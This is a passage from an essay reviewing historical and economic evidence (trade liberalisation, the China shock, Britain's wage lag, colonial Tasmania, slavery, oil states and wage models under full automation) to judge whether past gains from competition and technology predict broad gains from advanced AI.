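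India began to cut tariffs sharply in 1991. Petia Topalova's *Factor Immobility and Regional Impacts of Trade Liberalization* (2010) found that poverty fell more slowly in rural districts whose industries lost more protection from foreign competition. The effect was strongest among people least able to move, and in states whose labour laws made it hard for workers to change industries. Because the study compares districts with one another, it does not show whether the reform raised or lowered poverty in India as a whole.

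### Using geography to predict trade

Single episodes may not generalise, so other researchers have studied many countries together. In *Does Trade Cause Growth?*, Frankel and Romer (1999) used geography as an instrument, meaning something that affects trade and, they hoped, affects income only through trade. Belgium, for example, has many large neighbours and New Zealand has none, so Belgium would trade more even if the two had identical policies. They predicted each country's trade from its location and size, and found that countries with more predicted trade were richer. A rise of one percentage point in trade as a share of national income seemed to raise income per person by at least half a percent, although the margin of error was wide.

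The method's weak point is its assumption that geography affects income only through trade. Countries near the equator are often far from the big markets, but they also have more malaria, and many had colonial rulers who left bad institutions behind. Rodríguez and Rodrik (2001), in *Trade Policy and Economic Growth*, showed that the result did not hold once they accounted for such differences. They also criticised several popular measures of openness. One widely used index got most of its predictive power from black markets in currency and state control of exports, which are signs of a badly run economy in general. They found little evidence that lower trade barriers went with faster growth. Their question was partly different from Frankel and Romer's, since a country can trade a lot because of its location, whatever its government does. *Frankel and Romer revisited* (2019) found that the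 original method gives different answers depending on the year, the countries and the statistical technique.

James Feyrer, an economist at Dartmouth College, avoided the problem with the equator by using a change in the distances that matter to shippers. The cost of air freight fell by a factor of ten between 1955 and 2004. The sea voyage from Japan to Germany is almost 12,000 nautical miles and the flight is under 5,000, while the two routes from the American east coast to Germany are about equally long. Cheaper air freight therefore brought Japan and Germany closer together but did little for Germany and the United States. *Trade and Income* (Feyrer 2009) used these differences to predict how each country's trade would grow, and compared each country with its own past. A country's climate and colonial history had not changed, so they could not explain the result.

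Feyrer (2019) estimated that 10 percent more trade raised income per person by about 5 percent, and that trade could account for roughly 17 percent of the differences in countries' growth between 1960 and 1995. Because planes carry people as well as goods, Feyrer grants that his estimate may include the effects of foreign investment and of technology that travelled with engineers and managers. It may therefore reflect globalisation in general, not only trade.

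Feyrer then studied an event that affected only ships. Egypt suddenly closed the Suez Canal on 5 June 1967, at the start of the Six-Day War, and reopened it exactly eight years later. Feyrer (2009), in *Distance, Trade, and Income*, left out the countries that fought and their neighbours, and compared countries whose sea routes had become much longer with those whose routes had hardly changed. This time, 10 percent more trade raised income by about 2.5 percent. Feyrer concludes that trade in goods accounts for about half of the benefit of globalisation and other contacts for the rest. The figure may also be lower because eight years is too short for the full effect, since firms may not build new factories in response to a closure that could end at any time.

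These studies make it hard to argue that trade had no effect on income. The two Feyrer estimates imply that doubling trade raises income per person by between 19 and 41 percent. But the estimates are averages for whole countries, so they do not show who gained.

### Why competition can help or hurt innovation

Inventions probably account for more of the past two centuries' gains than exchange does, so it matters whether competition leads to more inventions. Competition could plausibly encourage firms to innovate to get ahead of their rivals, or discourage them because rivals would soon take the profits.

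*Competition and Innovation* (Philippe Aghion, Nicholas Bloom, Richard Blundell and colleagues, 2005) combined the two in one model, in which the effect of competition depends on whether a firm is level with its rival or behind it. In the following example, with invented numbers, a firm that has fallen behind earns nothing.

| Yearly profit | Weak competition | Strong competition |
|---|---|---|
| Firm level with its rival | 10 | 2 |
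| Firm ahead of its rival | 30 | 30 |
| Gain from pulling ahead | 20 | 28 |
| Gain from catching up | 10 | 2 |

Strong competition lowers the profits of two evenly matched firms, so each has more to gain from pulling ahead. But it gives a firm that is behind less reason to catch up, because catching up would put it in a price war. When competition is weak, many industries contain evenly matched firms, so more competition raises innovation. As some of those firms pull ahead, more industries end up with a leader and a follower that has less reason to innovate, and further competition reduces innovation. A graph of innovation against competition is therefore shaped like an upside-down U.

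They found this inverted U in data on 311 British firms from 1973 to 1994. They measured competition by how small profit margins were and innovation by patents, giving more weight to patents that later inventors cited often. Because successful inventions also raise profits, they used changes in competition that came from outside the firms, such as Margaret Thatcher's privatisations and the European single market. Aamir Hashmi (2013), in *Competition and Innovation: The Inverted-U Relationship Revisited*, repeated the analysis with American firms and found that innovation fell slightly as competition rose. He suggested that American industries had wider gaps between leaders and followers. This would fit the model, but it also means that nobody can tell whether more competition would raise or lower innovation in an industry without knowing a good deal about its firms.

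The evidence for the mechanism is stronger than the evidence for the exact shape of the relationship. In a laboratory experiment (Aghion, Bechtold, Cassar and colleagues 2018, *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*), participants playing firms chose how much to invest in research. More competition raised investment by players who were level with their rivals and lowered it among those who were behind, particularly when the game was short.

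### Chinese imports and patents

*Trade Induced Technical Change?* (Nicholas Bloom, Mirko Draca and John Van Reenen, 2016) studied firms in twelve European countries. After China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, Europe had to remove its quotas on Chinese textiles and clothing. For reasons that went back decades, some products had much tighter quotas than others, so makers of the tightly restricted products faced a bigger increase in competition. Among the exposed firms, the survivors patented more, bought more computers and became more productive, while firms with older technology shrank. Bloom and his co-authors attributed about 14 percent of Europe's technological upgrading from 2000 to 2007 to Chinese competition. They argued that firms had designers and engineers whose old products no longer sold, so firms gave up less by moving them to new ones. Total employment fell, and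 so did unskilled workers' share of it.

Douglas Campbell and Karsten Mau (2021) challenged the patent result in a comment in the same journal. They found that the link between Chinese imports and patenting was fragile once they allowed industries to follow different trends. In the data, patents per firm dropped steeply in exposed and unexposed industries alike, and the drop began before Chinese competition could have had much effect. Some of the drop may reflect later patents missing from the database.

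American data suggest the opposite effect. *Foreign Competition and Domestic Innovation* (David Autor, David Dorn, Gordon Hanson and colleagues, 2020) matched three decades of patents to the companies that owned them. Companies that faced more Chinese competition had lower sales and profits, spent less on research and produced fewer patents. The losses were larger among companies that were already less profitable. Here too the result depends on industry trends. Computer makers faced a lot of Chinese imports, but they were patenting more every year for unrelated reasons, and the harm to patenting does not show up without an adjustment for this.

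Both results could be true. The weaker American companies behaved much like the discouraged followers in Aghion's model, and European firms may have been closer to their rivals. In a survey of this research, *The Impact of Trade Liberalization on Firm Productivity and Innovation*, Pian Shu and Claudia Steinwender (2019) concluded that freer trade usually encourages innovation in developing countries, but that the evidence on import competition in rich countries is mixed. So the claim that competition always speeds up innovation is too strong. Patents are also an imperfect measure, since a firm can run its factory better without inventing anything.

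### How much innovators kept

Nordhaus's *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) is the source of the estimate, cited by Andreessen, that innovators keep about 2 percent of the value they create. Nordhaus used data on American nonfarm business as a whole rather than following individual inventions. He reasoned that if firms kept the savings from better technology, prices would fall by less than costs, so profit margins would widen whenever productivity rose. Between 1948 and 2001, they widened only a little. He estimated that innovators at first captured about 7 percent of the savings, and judged that this profit then shrank by about 20 percent a year as rivals copied them.

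A simplified calculation shows how these two numbers lead to 2 percent. Suppose an invention saves society $100 a year forever. The inventor keeps $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second, $4.48 in the third and so on. People value money less the longer they have to wait for it. If each amount is divided by 1.1 for every year of waiting, the savings are worth $1,100 today and the inventor's profits about $26. The inventor's share is therefore about 2.3 percent, close to Nordhaus's figure of 2.2 percent.

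The estimate depends on the 20 percent, which is partly a judgement. Nordhaus also counts all productivity growth as the value of innovation, including growth from public research or from workers gradually getting better at their jobs, which nobody could have charged for. This lowers the innovators' share. That share is an average over a whole economy, so it is compatible with a few enormous fortunes. The estimate also ends in 2001, before a handful of technology companies came to earn a large part of American profits.

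The innovator's small share also depends on copying. If no rival could imitate the inventor in the example, her share would stay at 7 percent, and she could probably have charged more from the start. So the small share that innovators kept in the past is evidence of what happens when competitors can catch up, and would be a poor guide to a market in which the leader could keep everyone else out.

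The other 98 percent went mostly to buyers, through lower prices. That is good evidence of broad gains, because nearly everyone is a buyer, but people benefit from low prices only if they have money to spend, and most people get that money from work. In *Who Profits from Patents?* (2019), Patrick Kline, Neviana Petkova, Heidi Williams and Owen Zidar studied how firms share the proceeds of invention with their workers. They compared companies whose patent applications were initially accepted with companies whose applications were initially rejected. Workers received about 30 cents of every extra dollar that a valuable patent earned. Most of this went to men and to people in the top half of the pay scale. Workers who had been at the company since the application gained the most, while new recruits were paid no more than before. The most likely reason is that experienced staff were hard to replace,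 which gave them bargaining power.

### The China shock

The best-known evidence on who loses from trade concerns the same surge in Chinese exports. In *The China Syndrome*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013) divided the United States into 722 commuting zones, areas in which people both live and work. A town that made furniture faced far more Chinese competition than one that made aircraft, so they used each zone's mix of industries to calculate the growth in Chinese imports per worker.

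Imports can also rise because Americans want to buy more of a product, which would help local producers. To remove this effect, the study predicted American imports from China using China's sales to eight other rich countries. If China's furniture sales also rose in Germany, Japan and Australia, it was probably because Chinese factories had become better or cheaper.

Chinese competition explained roughly a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing employment from 1990 to 2007. Each additional $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker over a decade reduced the share of working-age people with a manufacturing job by about 0.6 percentage points. It also reduced annual household earnings by about $550 per adult, while government payments rose by only $58 per person. A later paper, *Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s* (Acemoglu, Autor, Dorn and colleagues 2016), includes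 losses at suppliers and other local businesses, and estimates that 2 to 2.4 million jobs were lost in total between 1999 and 2011.

Most of the workers who lost out did not move to other jobs or other towns within a few years, although many economists had expected them to. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) found that employment rates and incomes in the exposed places were still depressed in 2019, even though the growth in Chinese imports had levelled off around 2010. *Places versus People* (2025), by the same three economists and two colleagues, used records that follow individual workers. It found that the number of jobs in the exposed places had more than recovered by 2019, but mainly because young people, immigrants, women and graduates had taken work in hospitals, schools, shops and restaurants, often at low pay. The former factory workers mostly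 did not share in the recovery.

Trade with China also benefited American consumers by lowering prices. In *What Are the Price Effects of Trade?*, Xavier Jaravel and Erick Sager (2019) estimated that when China's share of a market rose by one percentage point, prices fell by about 1.9 percent, largely because American producers had to cut their margins. They put the total benefit to consumers at around $400,000 for each job lost, and found that prices fell more for goods that poorer households buy. Their estimate of the gain to consumers is much higher than those from standard trade models. Using one such model in *Trade and Labor Market Dynamics*, Lorenzo Caliendo, Maximiliano Dvorkin and Fernando Parro (2019) calculated that the shock eliminated about 550,000 manufacturing jobs and raised American welfare by 0.2 percent overall.

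The national job losses are also less certain than the local ones. Comparing zones shows how much worse the furniture town did than the aircraft town, but it misses anything that helped both. *US Exports and Employment* (Feenstra, Ma and Xu, 2019) found that growing American exports created almost as many jobs from 1991 to 2007 as Chinese imports destroyed, though the new jobs often went to other people in other places. The gains were probably large enough to compensate the people who lost out, but government payments fell far short of doing so.

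### A competitor that needed workers too

In all these cases, employers still needed human labour, which affected who gained. Japanese cotton workers could go into silk and tea. In India, the people who could not move fared worst after 1991, and in American companies the staff hardest to replace got most of the patent money. Competition usually helped workers who could move or were hard to replace, and often harmed the rest.

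The China shock is the closest of these cases to competition from AI, because it exposed millions of people to competition from workers who did similar work for much less pay. But manufacturing accounted for only about 13 percent of American jobs in 2000, and Chinese factories could not compete for jobs that must be done in person, such as nursing. The supply of Chinese workers was also limited. As factories hired more of them, their wages rose severalfold, which weakened their advantage and let them buy more goods from other countries. Advanced AI could compete for nursing jobs too, at least with a suitable robot, and its owners could meet higher demand by making more copies. Whether that would push wages down or up depends on what remains scarce. The estimates from Japan, India and the United States cannot settle the question, because none of them covers a competitor that could replace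 labour in general.

The methods may also work less well for AI. Nearly all depend on comparing people who faced a change with similar people who did not. If AI spreads through every region and occupation within a few years, there may be hardly anyone unaffected to use as a comparison.

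## People left worse off by competition

Before some American factory workers lost out to Chinese imports, competition or new technology had often raised total output while leaving other groups poorer, less free or dead. These groups lacked different supporting conditions, so comparing them helps show which conditions mattered.

### Britain's delayed wage growth

Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker in Britain rose by 46 percent, but the average real wage (pay adjusted for prices) rose by only 12 percent. Allen (2009), in *Engels’ pause*, named this lag after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845. The lag was ending around that time. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90 percent and real wages by 123 percent.

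| Growth per year | Output per worker | Real wage |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

From 1780 to 1900, wages grew about 2.5-fold and output per worker about 2.8-fold, so workers eventually got most of the gains. This supports the argument from past progress, but workers had to wait for those gains, and someone who started work at age ten in 1790 would have been 60 in 1840.

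In Allen's explanation, the new technology caused both the lag and the recovery. Suppose 100 weavers mind one loom each, and an invention lets each mind two. The mills now need only 50 weavers for their 100 looms, so weavers compete for jobs, wages stagnate and profits rise. The owners spend the profits on more looms. Once there are 200 looms, all 100 weavers have work again, and mills have to compete for them. Allen estimates that the return on capital rose from about 10 percent a year in the late eighteenth century to over 20 percent by the mid-nineteenth, and that these profits paid for the investment that ended the lag.

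The recovery in this example depends on looms and weavers being gross complements, so it would not happen if the looms could mind themselves.

Historians disagree about how much workers lost. Gregory Clark, who doubts Maddison's early income figures, thinks manual workers' real incomes rose much faster than output per person. Allen replies that Clark's wage and output series do not convincingly improve on the older ones. Crafts (2022), in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, accepts that what workers could buy grew more slowly than output per worker, but finds that labour's share of national income changed little. Both can be true if the goods workers made got cheaper relative to the goods they bought. For example, if a spinner is always paid half the value of her yarn, her employer's share stays the same when yarn gets cheaper and bread does not, but she may be able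 to buy little extra bread even if she spins much more of it.

On this view, expensive food was a large part of the problem. Wars and bad harvests raised food prices, and the Corn Laws, which restricted grain imports, kept them high until 1846. Allen considers these events incidental because his model reproduces the lag without them. He also measured the labour share in the prices of the day and found that it still fell, from 50 percent in 1801 to 45 percent in 1841. This fall is fairly small, and if Crafts is right, the period is a weak precedent for machines reducing labour's share.

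Some of the harm also does not show up in averages. Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney (1998) estimated that life expectancy in Britain's large provincial cities fell from about 35 years in the 1820s to 29 in the 1830s.

Employers needed workers throughout, so the labour condition held, but workers' bargaining power was much weaker. Parliament banned trade unions from 1799 to 1824 and made machine-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and most men could not vote until 1884. Since wages were growing well before 1884, scarce labour probably helped workers sooner than the vote did.

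This may not have been the only time wages lagged behind output. In *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market*, Allen (2021) divides four centuries of British and American history into four phases. Output per worker grew in all four, but the average real wage was flat during the industrial revolution and again in the period since the 1970s. The recent figures depend a good deal on the method of adjusting for prices and on whether benefits such as health insurance are counted.

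### Enclosure

In the same period, Parliament passed several thousand acts that turned open fields and common land into private farms, covering about a fifth of England. *The Economic Effects of the English Parliamentary Enclosures* (Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer, 2022) found that enclosure raised crop yields and made landownership more unequal. Poor families lost places to graze animals and gather fuel. Jane Humphries (1990) estimated that a cow kept on the common could bring in nearly half as much as a farm labourer earned.

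When common land was enclosed, officials compensated people who had a legal title to use it, but many who had used it only by custom got nothing. This was legal because a Parliament of landowners could change what the law protected. This complaint is better supported than the popular claim that enclosure drove peasants off the land and into the factories. Allen rejects that claim, noting that the poor law paid men to stay in the countryside.

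### People and animals who could not refuse

Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, argues that the closest precedent for a very bad AI outcome is what colonialism did to indigenous societies, and that earlier automation may be the wrong comparison. In this outcome, which he presents as extreme and unlikely, an elite with capable machines no longer depends on everyone else. The table compares Tasmania, one of the worst colonial cases, with a group whose labour was in great demand and with two kinds of animal.

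| Group | Earlier number | Later number | What others wanted from them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aboriginal people in Tasmania | perhaps 3,000–8,000 (1803) | 47 survivors in the government's settlement (1847) | Their land |
| Enslaved people in the United States | 0.7 million (1790) | 4 million (1860) | Their labour |
| Horses and mules in the United States | about 26 million (around 1918) | about 3 million (1960) | Their labour, until engines replaced it |
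| Land animals slaughtered for food each year, worldwide | about 8 billion (1961) | over 80 billion (2020s) | Their bodies |

British colonists arrived in Tasmania in 1803. Seal hunters on the coast traded dogs, flour and tobacco with Aboriginal communities, though some abducted women. Sheep farming then spread across the grasslands where Aboriginal people hunted, and much of the wool went to British mills. The farmers had little use for Aboriginal workers, because Britain was sending convicts to the colony, more than 70,000 in all. Officials in London had ordered colonists to treat Aboriginal people kindly, but courts would not hear Aboriginal witnesses, since they could not swear a Christian oath. In 1828, after years of killings on both sides, the governor declared martial law against Aboriginal people. He later exiled about 200 survivors to Flinders Island, where most died of disease.

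Keith Windschuttle (2002) counted far fewer killings than other historians and mainly blamed disease, a view most specialists reject. The Aboriginal population did not die out, partly because some women had children with sealers on the nearby islands. About 30,000 Tasmanians identified as Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander in the 2021 census.

The Māori of New Zealand had more to bargain with than the Aboriginal Tasmanians. They sold wheat and potatoes to the colonists, bought muskets and signed a treaty with Britain in 1840. They still lost most of their land, and their numbers fell from roughly 100,000 in 1769 to 42,000 in 1896. The decline was disastrous, but proportionally much smaller than in Tasmania. Being useful and hard to defeat seems to have helped the Māori, though they were also far more numerous to begin with.

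Being useful did not protect enslaved Americans. Their labour became more valuable as British mills demanded more cotton, and the American harvest grew from about 3,000 bales in 1790 to around 4 million in 1860. Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode (2008) found that the amount an enslaved worker picked per day roughly quadrupled between 1801 and 1862, which they attribute mostly to better cotton plants. In a free labour market, planters competing for these workers would have had to offer them higher wages. Planters' competition instead raised the price of enslaved people, and the money went to the seller. In New Orleans, the price of a young male field hand rose from about $600 in the early 1800s to about $1,800 in 1860. Traders and migrating owners also moved about a million people to the cotton states, often separating families.

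The need for human labour produced broad gains only where workers also owned their labour and were free to leave.

Horses, Turchin's extreme case, eventually lost their work to engines, but steam at first increased the demand for them because railways carried goods between stations and horses hauled them the rest of the way. The United States had about 4.3 million horses and mules in 1840 and several times as many by 1900, after sixty years of railway building. Trucks and tractors, however, could also do the hauling that railways had left to horses. Someone who had watched horses prosper alongside steam could have wrongly concluded that the petrol engine was no threat to them either.

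The comparison between horses and people is limited. Horse numbers fell largely because owners bred fewer foals, and a foal that is never born does not suffer. Many of the several million horses in America today are companions and probably live better than cart horses did. But they depend on owners who like horses and can afford them.

Farmed animals show that a population can grow while its members live badly. Chicken producers compete on price, so they favour birds that grow quickly. Martin Zuidhof and colleagues (2014) raised a 1957 breed and a 2005 breed on the same feed. At eight weeks, the older breed weighed 0.9 kilograms and the newer one 4.2. Toby Knowles and colleagues (2008) assessed 51,000 British meat chickens at around 40 days old and found that more than a quarter walked badly. Shoppers gained cheap meat, and producers who treated the birds better had higher costs to recover.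 Some governments have intervened. The European Union, for example, banned the barest cages for laying hens from 2012. The hens could not bargain for this change themselves, so they had to rely on human sympathy.

### Failures of rights or failures of exchange?

Defenders of markets can reply that the Aboriginal Tasmanians' grasslands were stolen, and that enslaved people were kidnapped and forced to pick cotton. Andreessen's claim that both sides expect to gain applies only to voluntary sales, so these cases cannot refute it. On this view, the remedy would be more secure property rights, including everyone's right to their own body.

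Slavery made cotton cheap and planters rich, but economic evidence suggests that it was not positive-sum once the costs to enslaved people are counted. National accounts leave those costs out. *One Giant Leap* (Richard Hornbeck and Trevon Logan, 2023) includes them and estimates that emancipation brought gains equivalent to raising American productivity by 4 to 35 percent.

The reply explains the British wage lag less well. Employers and workers agreed on wages, and customers who bought machine-made cloth harmed handloom weavers without violating their legal rights. The same is true of Americans who bought Chinese furniture. Enclosure is harder to classify because it was legal but destroyed customary rights.

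The reply also treats rights as fixed, but people with economic power can help decide who has them. Cotton gave planters more reason to defend slavery and more money to defend it. The Constitution gave slave states extra seats in Congress by counting three-fifths of the people they enslaved, and planters used their influence to obtain the harsh Fugitive Slave Act of 1850. In Tasmania, British demand for wool made the grasslands more valuable to the colonists who were taking them. In both cases, voluntary sales made it more profitable to steal labor or land elsewhere.

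Parliament voted in 1833 to abolish slavery in most of the British Empire, against the interests of wealthy planters, although it paid £20 million to the owners and nothing to the enslaved. So rights can expand in a competitive economy, even at the expense of profits. The reply is a good defence of voluntary exchange as an ideal, but the argument from past progress is a prediction. To accept that prediction, people need some reason to expect that whoever controls advanced AI, or the AI systems themselves, will respect rights that they have the power to ignore.

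### Competition between states

States also compete, and no higher authority protects the losers. One possible benefit is that governments accept useful inventions for fear of falling behind. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad (2021) start from the observation that most countries get most of their technology from abroad, and that established industries often persuade governments to keep it out. A government with strong rivals has more reason to overrule those industries.

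They tested this with data on twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. They measured the concentration of power from each state's share of the world's population, city dwellers, soldiers, military spending, energy use, and iron and steel. The measure is low when many states have similar capabilities and high when a few dominate. When concentration fell by one standard deviation, a fairly ordinary change, the use of new technologies per person grew by 5.6 percent a year instead of 4.26 percent.

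In Sweden, for example, parliament rejected state funding for railways for more than 25 years. After the Crimean War broke out in 1853, supporters of railways began to compare them to fortifications, and parliament soon agreed to pay. By the early 1870s, railway building took almost 15 percent of government revenue, and the trains cut freight rates by more than half.

The study has over 80,000 combinations of country, technology and year, but every country in a given year faces the same worldwide balance of power. The statistics are therefore less conclusive than the number of observations suggests, because they draw on only 188 years of a single world history. Milner and Solstad show that changes in concentration help predict later changes in adoption, and not the reverse, but they acknowledge that this does not prove causation. The pattern held in many checks, such as leaving out the great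 powers or particular kinds of technology.

Even if the effect is real, the number of tractors or telephones in a country is a poor measure of how its people live. Milner and Solstad also find that periods of less concentrated power had more military disputes, military spending and wars. When they left out televisions and cash machines, which they thought least useful in a conflict, the estimated effect grew by about 20 percent. This suggests that rivalry speeds up the adoption of technologies that make a state strong, whether or not they do much for its citizens.

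*Anarchy as Architect*, an article by Morgan MacInnes, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe in International Studies Quarterly (2024), argues that competition between states favours whatever internal structure is most effective under the technology of the day, whether or not it serves the people who live under it. In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2022) considers what this could mean for AI. He writes that the past two centuries were good for workers and liberal institutions, but that this "arguably depended" on both being economically and militarily useful alongside the new technologies.

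Military rivalry can favour opposite institutions at different times, as it did in Russia. In the seventeenth century, the Russian army relied on noble cavalrymen who lived off the work of peasants, and the law code of 1649 bound those peasants permanently to the land. Two centuries later, Russia lost the Crimean War to richer industrial powers, and many historians consider that defeat one reason the tsar freed the serfs in 1861. Mass armies also gave ordinary men bargaining power. Swedish campaigners for the vote around 1900 used the slogan "one man, one gun, one vote". A state that could fight with machines would have less reason to listen to such demands.

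Competition constrains states only loosely. The political scientist Matthew Rendall points out that countries as different as Norway, Niger and North Korea all survive. He thinks the pressure is much stronger on great powers, where it often rewards risky and aggressive behaviour. Rivalry also doesn't reliably make states more effective. According to *Military Rivalries, Alliances and Taxation*, several studies find that military pressure raised government revenue, but others find that it weakened states in Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa. The pressure that MacInnes and his co-authors identify is real, but it is probably too weak for us to predict from it what kind of government a particular country will have.

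### Governments that do not need taxpayers

Oil states are a more direct test of what happens when governments stop needing their people. A ruler who depends on taxes needs productive citizens and has to persuade or force them to pay, while one who sells oil can hire foreign engineers, buy off opponents and fund a large police force. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries and found that those relying more on oil and mineral exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for income and other differences.

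In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged the claim that oil and mineral wealth makes countries less democratic. They compared each country with its own past, using records that go back to 1800, to avoid mistaking older differences between countries for effects of oil. Saudi Arabia, for example, was already a monarchy before anyone found oil there. They found that growing dependence on oil and minerals did not generally make countries less democratic, and in some of their tests it went with more democracy. Venezuela became a democracy in 1958, when it was already a major oil exporter.

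Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data and found that oil did hinder transitions to democracy after the 1970s. Before then, foreign companies kept much of the profit. Once governments nationalised their oil industries, the money went directly to rulers. This plausibly explains the difference and fits the theory well. But Andersen and Ross split the data after seeing the earlier result, and a few decades of mostly Middle Eastern and African cases cannot rule out other explanations.

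An experiment supports one part of the theory. *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (Weigel 2020) studied a property tax campaign in Kananga, a city in the Democratic Republic of Congo, where the government sent tax collectors to randomly chosen neighbourhoods. Residents there were about 5 percentage points more likely than those in other neighbourhoods to attend a town hall meeting or submit an evaluation of the government. Taxes do seem to make people demand more of a government, but it may not give them more in response.

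Rulers with resource money have also varied widely in how they treat their citizens. Qatar gives its citizens free health care, schooling and well-paid government jobs, and does not tax their wages. They have little political power but live comfortably, which resembles the relative disempowerment that Barnett finds acceptable. Most of Qatar's residents, however, are migrant workers who do not get the same benefits. In Equatorial Guinea, the same president has ruled since 1979, and child mortality is far higher than in most countries with similar incomes. Norway was already a stable democracy with honest officials when it found oil in 1969, and it remained one. Oil money seems to strengthen whoever already holds power, so its effects depend heavily on who that is.

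In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine expect governments and companies that live on AI revenue to neglect people, much as some oil states have. Kulveit and his co-authors similarly expect that states funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to ensure citizens are represented. Carvalho adds that elites might want to undo reforms such as public education, and would see no benefit to themselves in paying everyone a basic income.

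The evidence from oil supports a weaker claim. If Haber and Menaldo are right, money from sources other than taxpayers does not generally produce dictatorship. Even on Ross's account, oil mainly helps existing autocrats stay in power and does not usually bring down established democracies. Norway may therefore be a better guide than Equatorial Guinea to what will happen in the rich democracies that expect to earn the most from AI. AI companies also differ from oil wells in that, at least at first, many of their customers are ordinary people or businesses that sell to ordinary people, so the companies have some interest in those people having money.

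In other respects, the comparison with oil may understate the danger. Oil revenue pays for a government, but every oil state still needs clerks, police officers and soldiers to do its work. Most of them have families among the population, and they can refuse an order. In 2011, much of Libya's army deserted rather than fight for Muammar Gaddafi, despite his oil revenue. Advanced AI could both provide the revenue and do these jobs, so a government could rule without human help, which no oil state has ever been able to do.

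Revenue could change more in countries that now depend on taxing workers. Personal income taxes and social security contributions bring in about half of tax revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. If wages fell sharply, governments would have to replace much of that money, probably by taxing profits, property or spending. A tax on a few large AI companies might be easier to collect than one on millions of workers, but it would give those companies more influence over the governments that relied on them.

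## Economic models of wages and ownership under full automation

If machines could do most work, how much governments relied on taxing AI companies would depend on what happened to wages. No historical record covers that case, so economists model it. Most of these models predict that labour's share of income would shrink, often towards zero. They differ on whether workers would earn less in absolute terms, a question that matters more for the argument from past progress.

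### Why more machines have meant higher pay

A production function is a formula that turns quantities of capital and labour into output. A common one is

Y = (½Kʳ + ½Lʳ)¹ᐟʳ, where r = 1 − 1/σ.

Y is output, K is capital and L is labour, with capital and labour given equal weight. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily firms replace one with the other. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the cost of machines and firms respond by using 2 percent more machines per worker, σ is 2. Capital and labour are gross complements when σ is below 1 and gross substitutes when it is above 1.

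Both economies in the table start with one machine per worker, and each worker produces 1 unit of output and earns half of it. The table shows what happens as the owners add machines, assuming that employers pay each worker the amount one more worker would add to output.

| Machines per worker | Labour's share (σ = 0.5) | Wage (σ = 0.5) | Labour's share (σ = 2) | Wage (σ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
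| 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 91% | 1.65 | 24% | 1.04 |
| 100 | 99% | 1.96 | 9% | 2.75 |

Labour's share of output can fall while wages rise. Consider two economies that differ only in the elasticity of substitution between machines and labour. Ten times as many machines raise the wage in both. With an elasticity of 0.5, extra machines are nearly useless without people to run them, so their owners compete for workers and labour's share rises. With an elasticity of 2, machines stay useful as they multiply. Labour's share halves to about a quarter, but output per worker rises to 4.3 units, so the wage about doubles. With a hundred machines per worker, workers in the second economy get only 9 percent of output but earn more than workers in the first, who get 99 percent.

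Capital does not seem to have replaced labour easily in past economies. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, cites a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies that supports this, at least for the United States. Trammell and Patel add that most inventions save labour rather than capital, which would be odd if labour were not the scarcer of the two. This fits Allen's account of how the British wage lag ended.

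In this formula, extra capital never lowers the wage, however high the elasticity. Wages can fall only if something else changes, for example if machines become able to do work that only people could do before, or if they use up something that people also need.

### The most an employer would pay

*Dos Capital*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Paul Crowley asking why anyone would employ him if AI could do everything he does, better and for less than he spends on food. If an hour of AI costs c and does as much of a task as a person does in k hours, an employer can buy the equivalent of one hour of human work for c/k, so nobody who does that task can charge more than c/k per hour. This assumes that buyers don't care who does the work and that enough AI is available at that price.

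The table works through two cases with invented numbers. Suppose that a person needs $3 a day to survive.

| | Cheap computing power | Scarce computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of an hour of AI (c) | $1 | $200 |
| Hours of human work it does (k) | 10 | 4 |
| Highest possible hourly wage (c/k) | $0.10 | $50 |
| Highest possible pay for eight hours | $0.80 | $400 |

People would still have a comparative advantage in something, because AI would be further ahead in some tasks than in others. In the cheap case, someone who found a task where k was only 2 could earn up to 50 cents an hour, or $4 a day. That is barely enough to live on, and comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that such a task exists.

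The cost of AI depends on what else it could be doing. If a chip can earn $200 an hour designing drugs, its owner won't rent it out for less to answer phones. Better AI can make computing more expensive. Patel, in *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, notes that the H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia, costs more to rent than it did three years ago, although much better chips now exist. He attributes this to smarter models, which make each hour of computing more valuable.

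Cheap AI would lower prices as well as wages. If food took only labor to produce, its price would fall as far as wages did, and a day's pay would buy as much food as before. But food also takes land, water and energy. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz (2019) consider a future in which machines compete with people for such resources. They compare it to Malthus's theory of population, with machines as the growing population.

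Suppose a field supplies wheat for 1,000 loaves a year and the farmer pays $1,000 in rent, so land adds $1 to the price of a loaf. An AI company then offers the landowner $10,000 a year to cover the field with solar panels. If the farmer matches that offer, the landowner gets richer and land adds $10 to the price of each loaf. People whose pay has not risen can afford less bread, although nobody has robbed them or broken a contract.

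Wages could in theory fall below subsistence without any theft, but only if AI is cheap and there is some necessity that AI cannot make cheap. This danger may be a long way off. Trammell and Patel put the share of world income that goes to owners of natural resources at only about 5 percent, and it shows few signs of rising. AI might also find ways to grow more food on less land.

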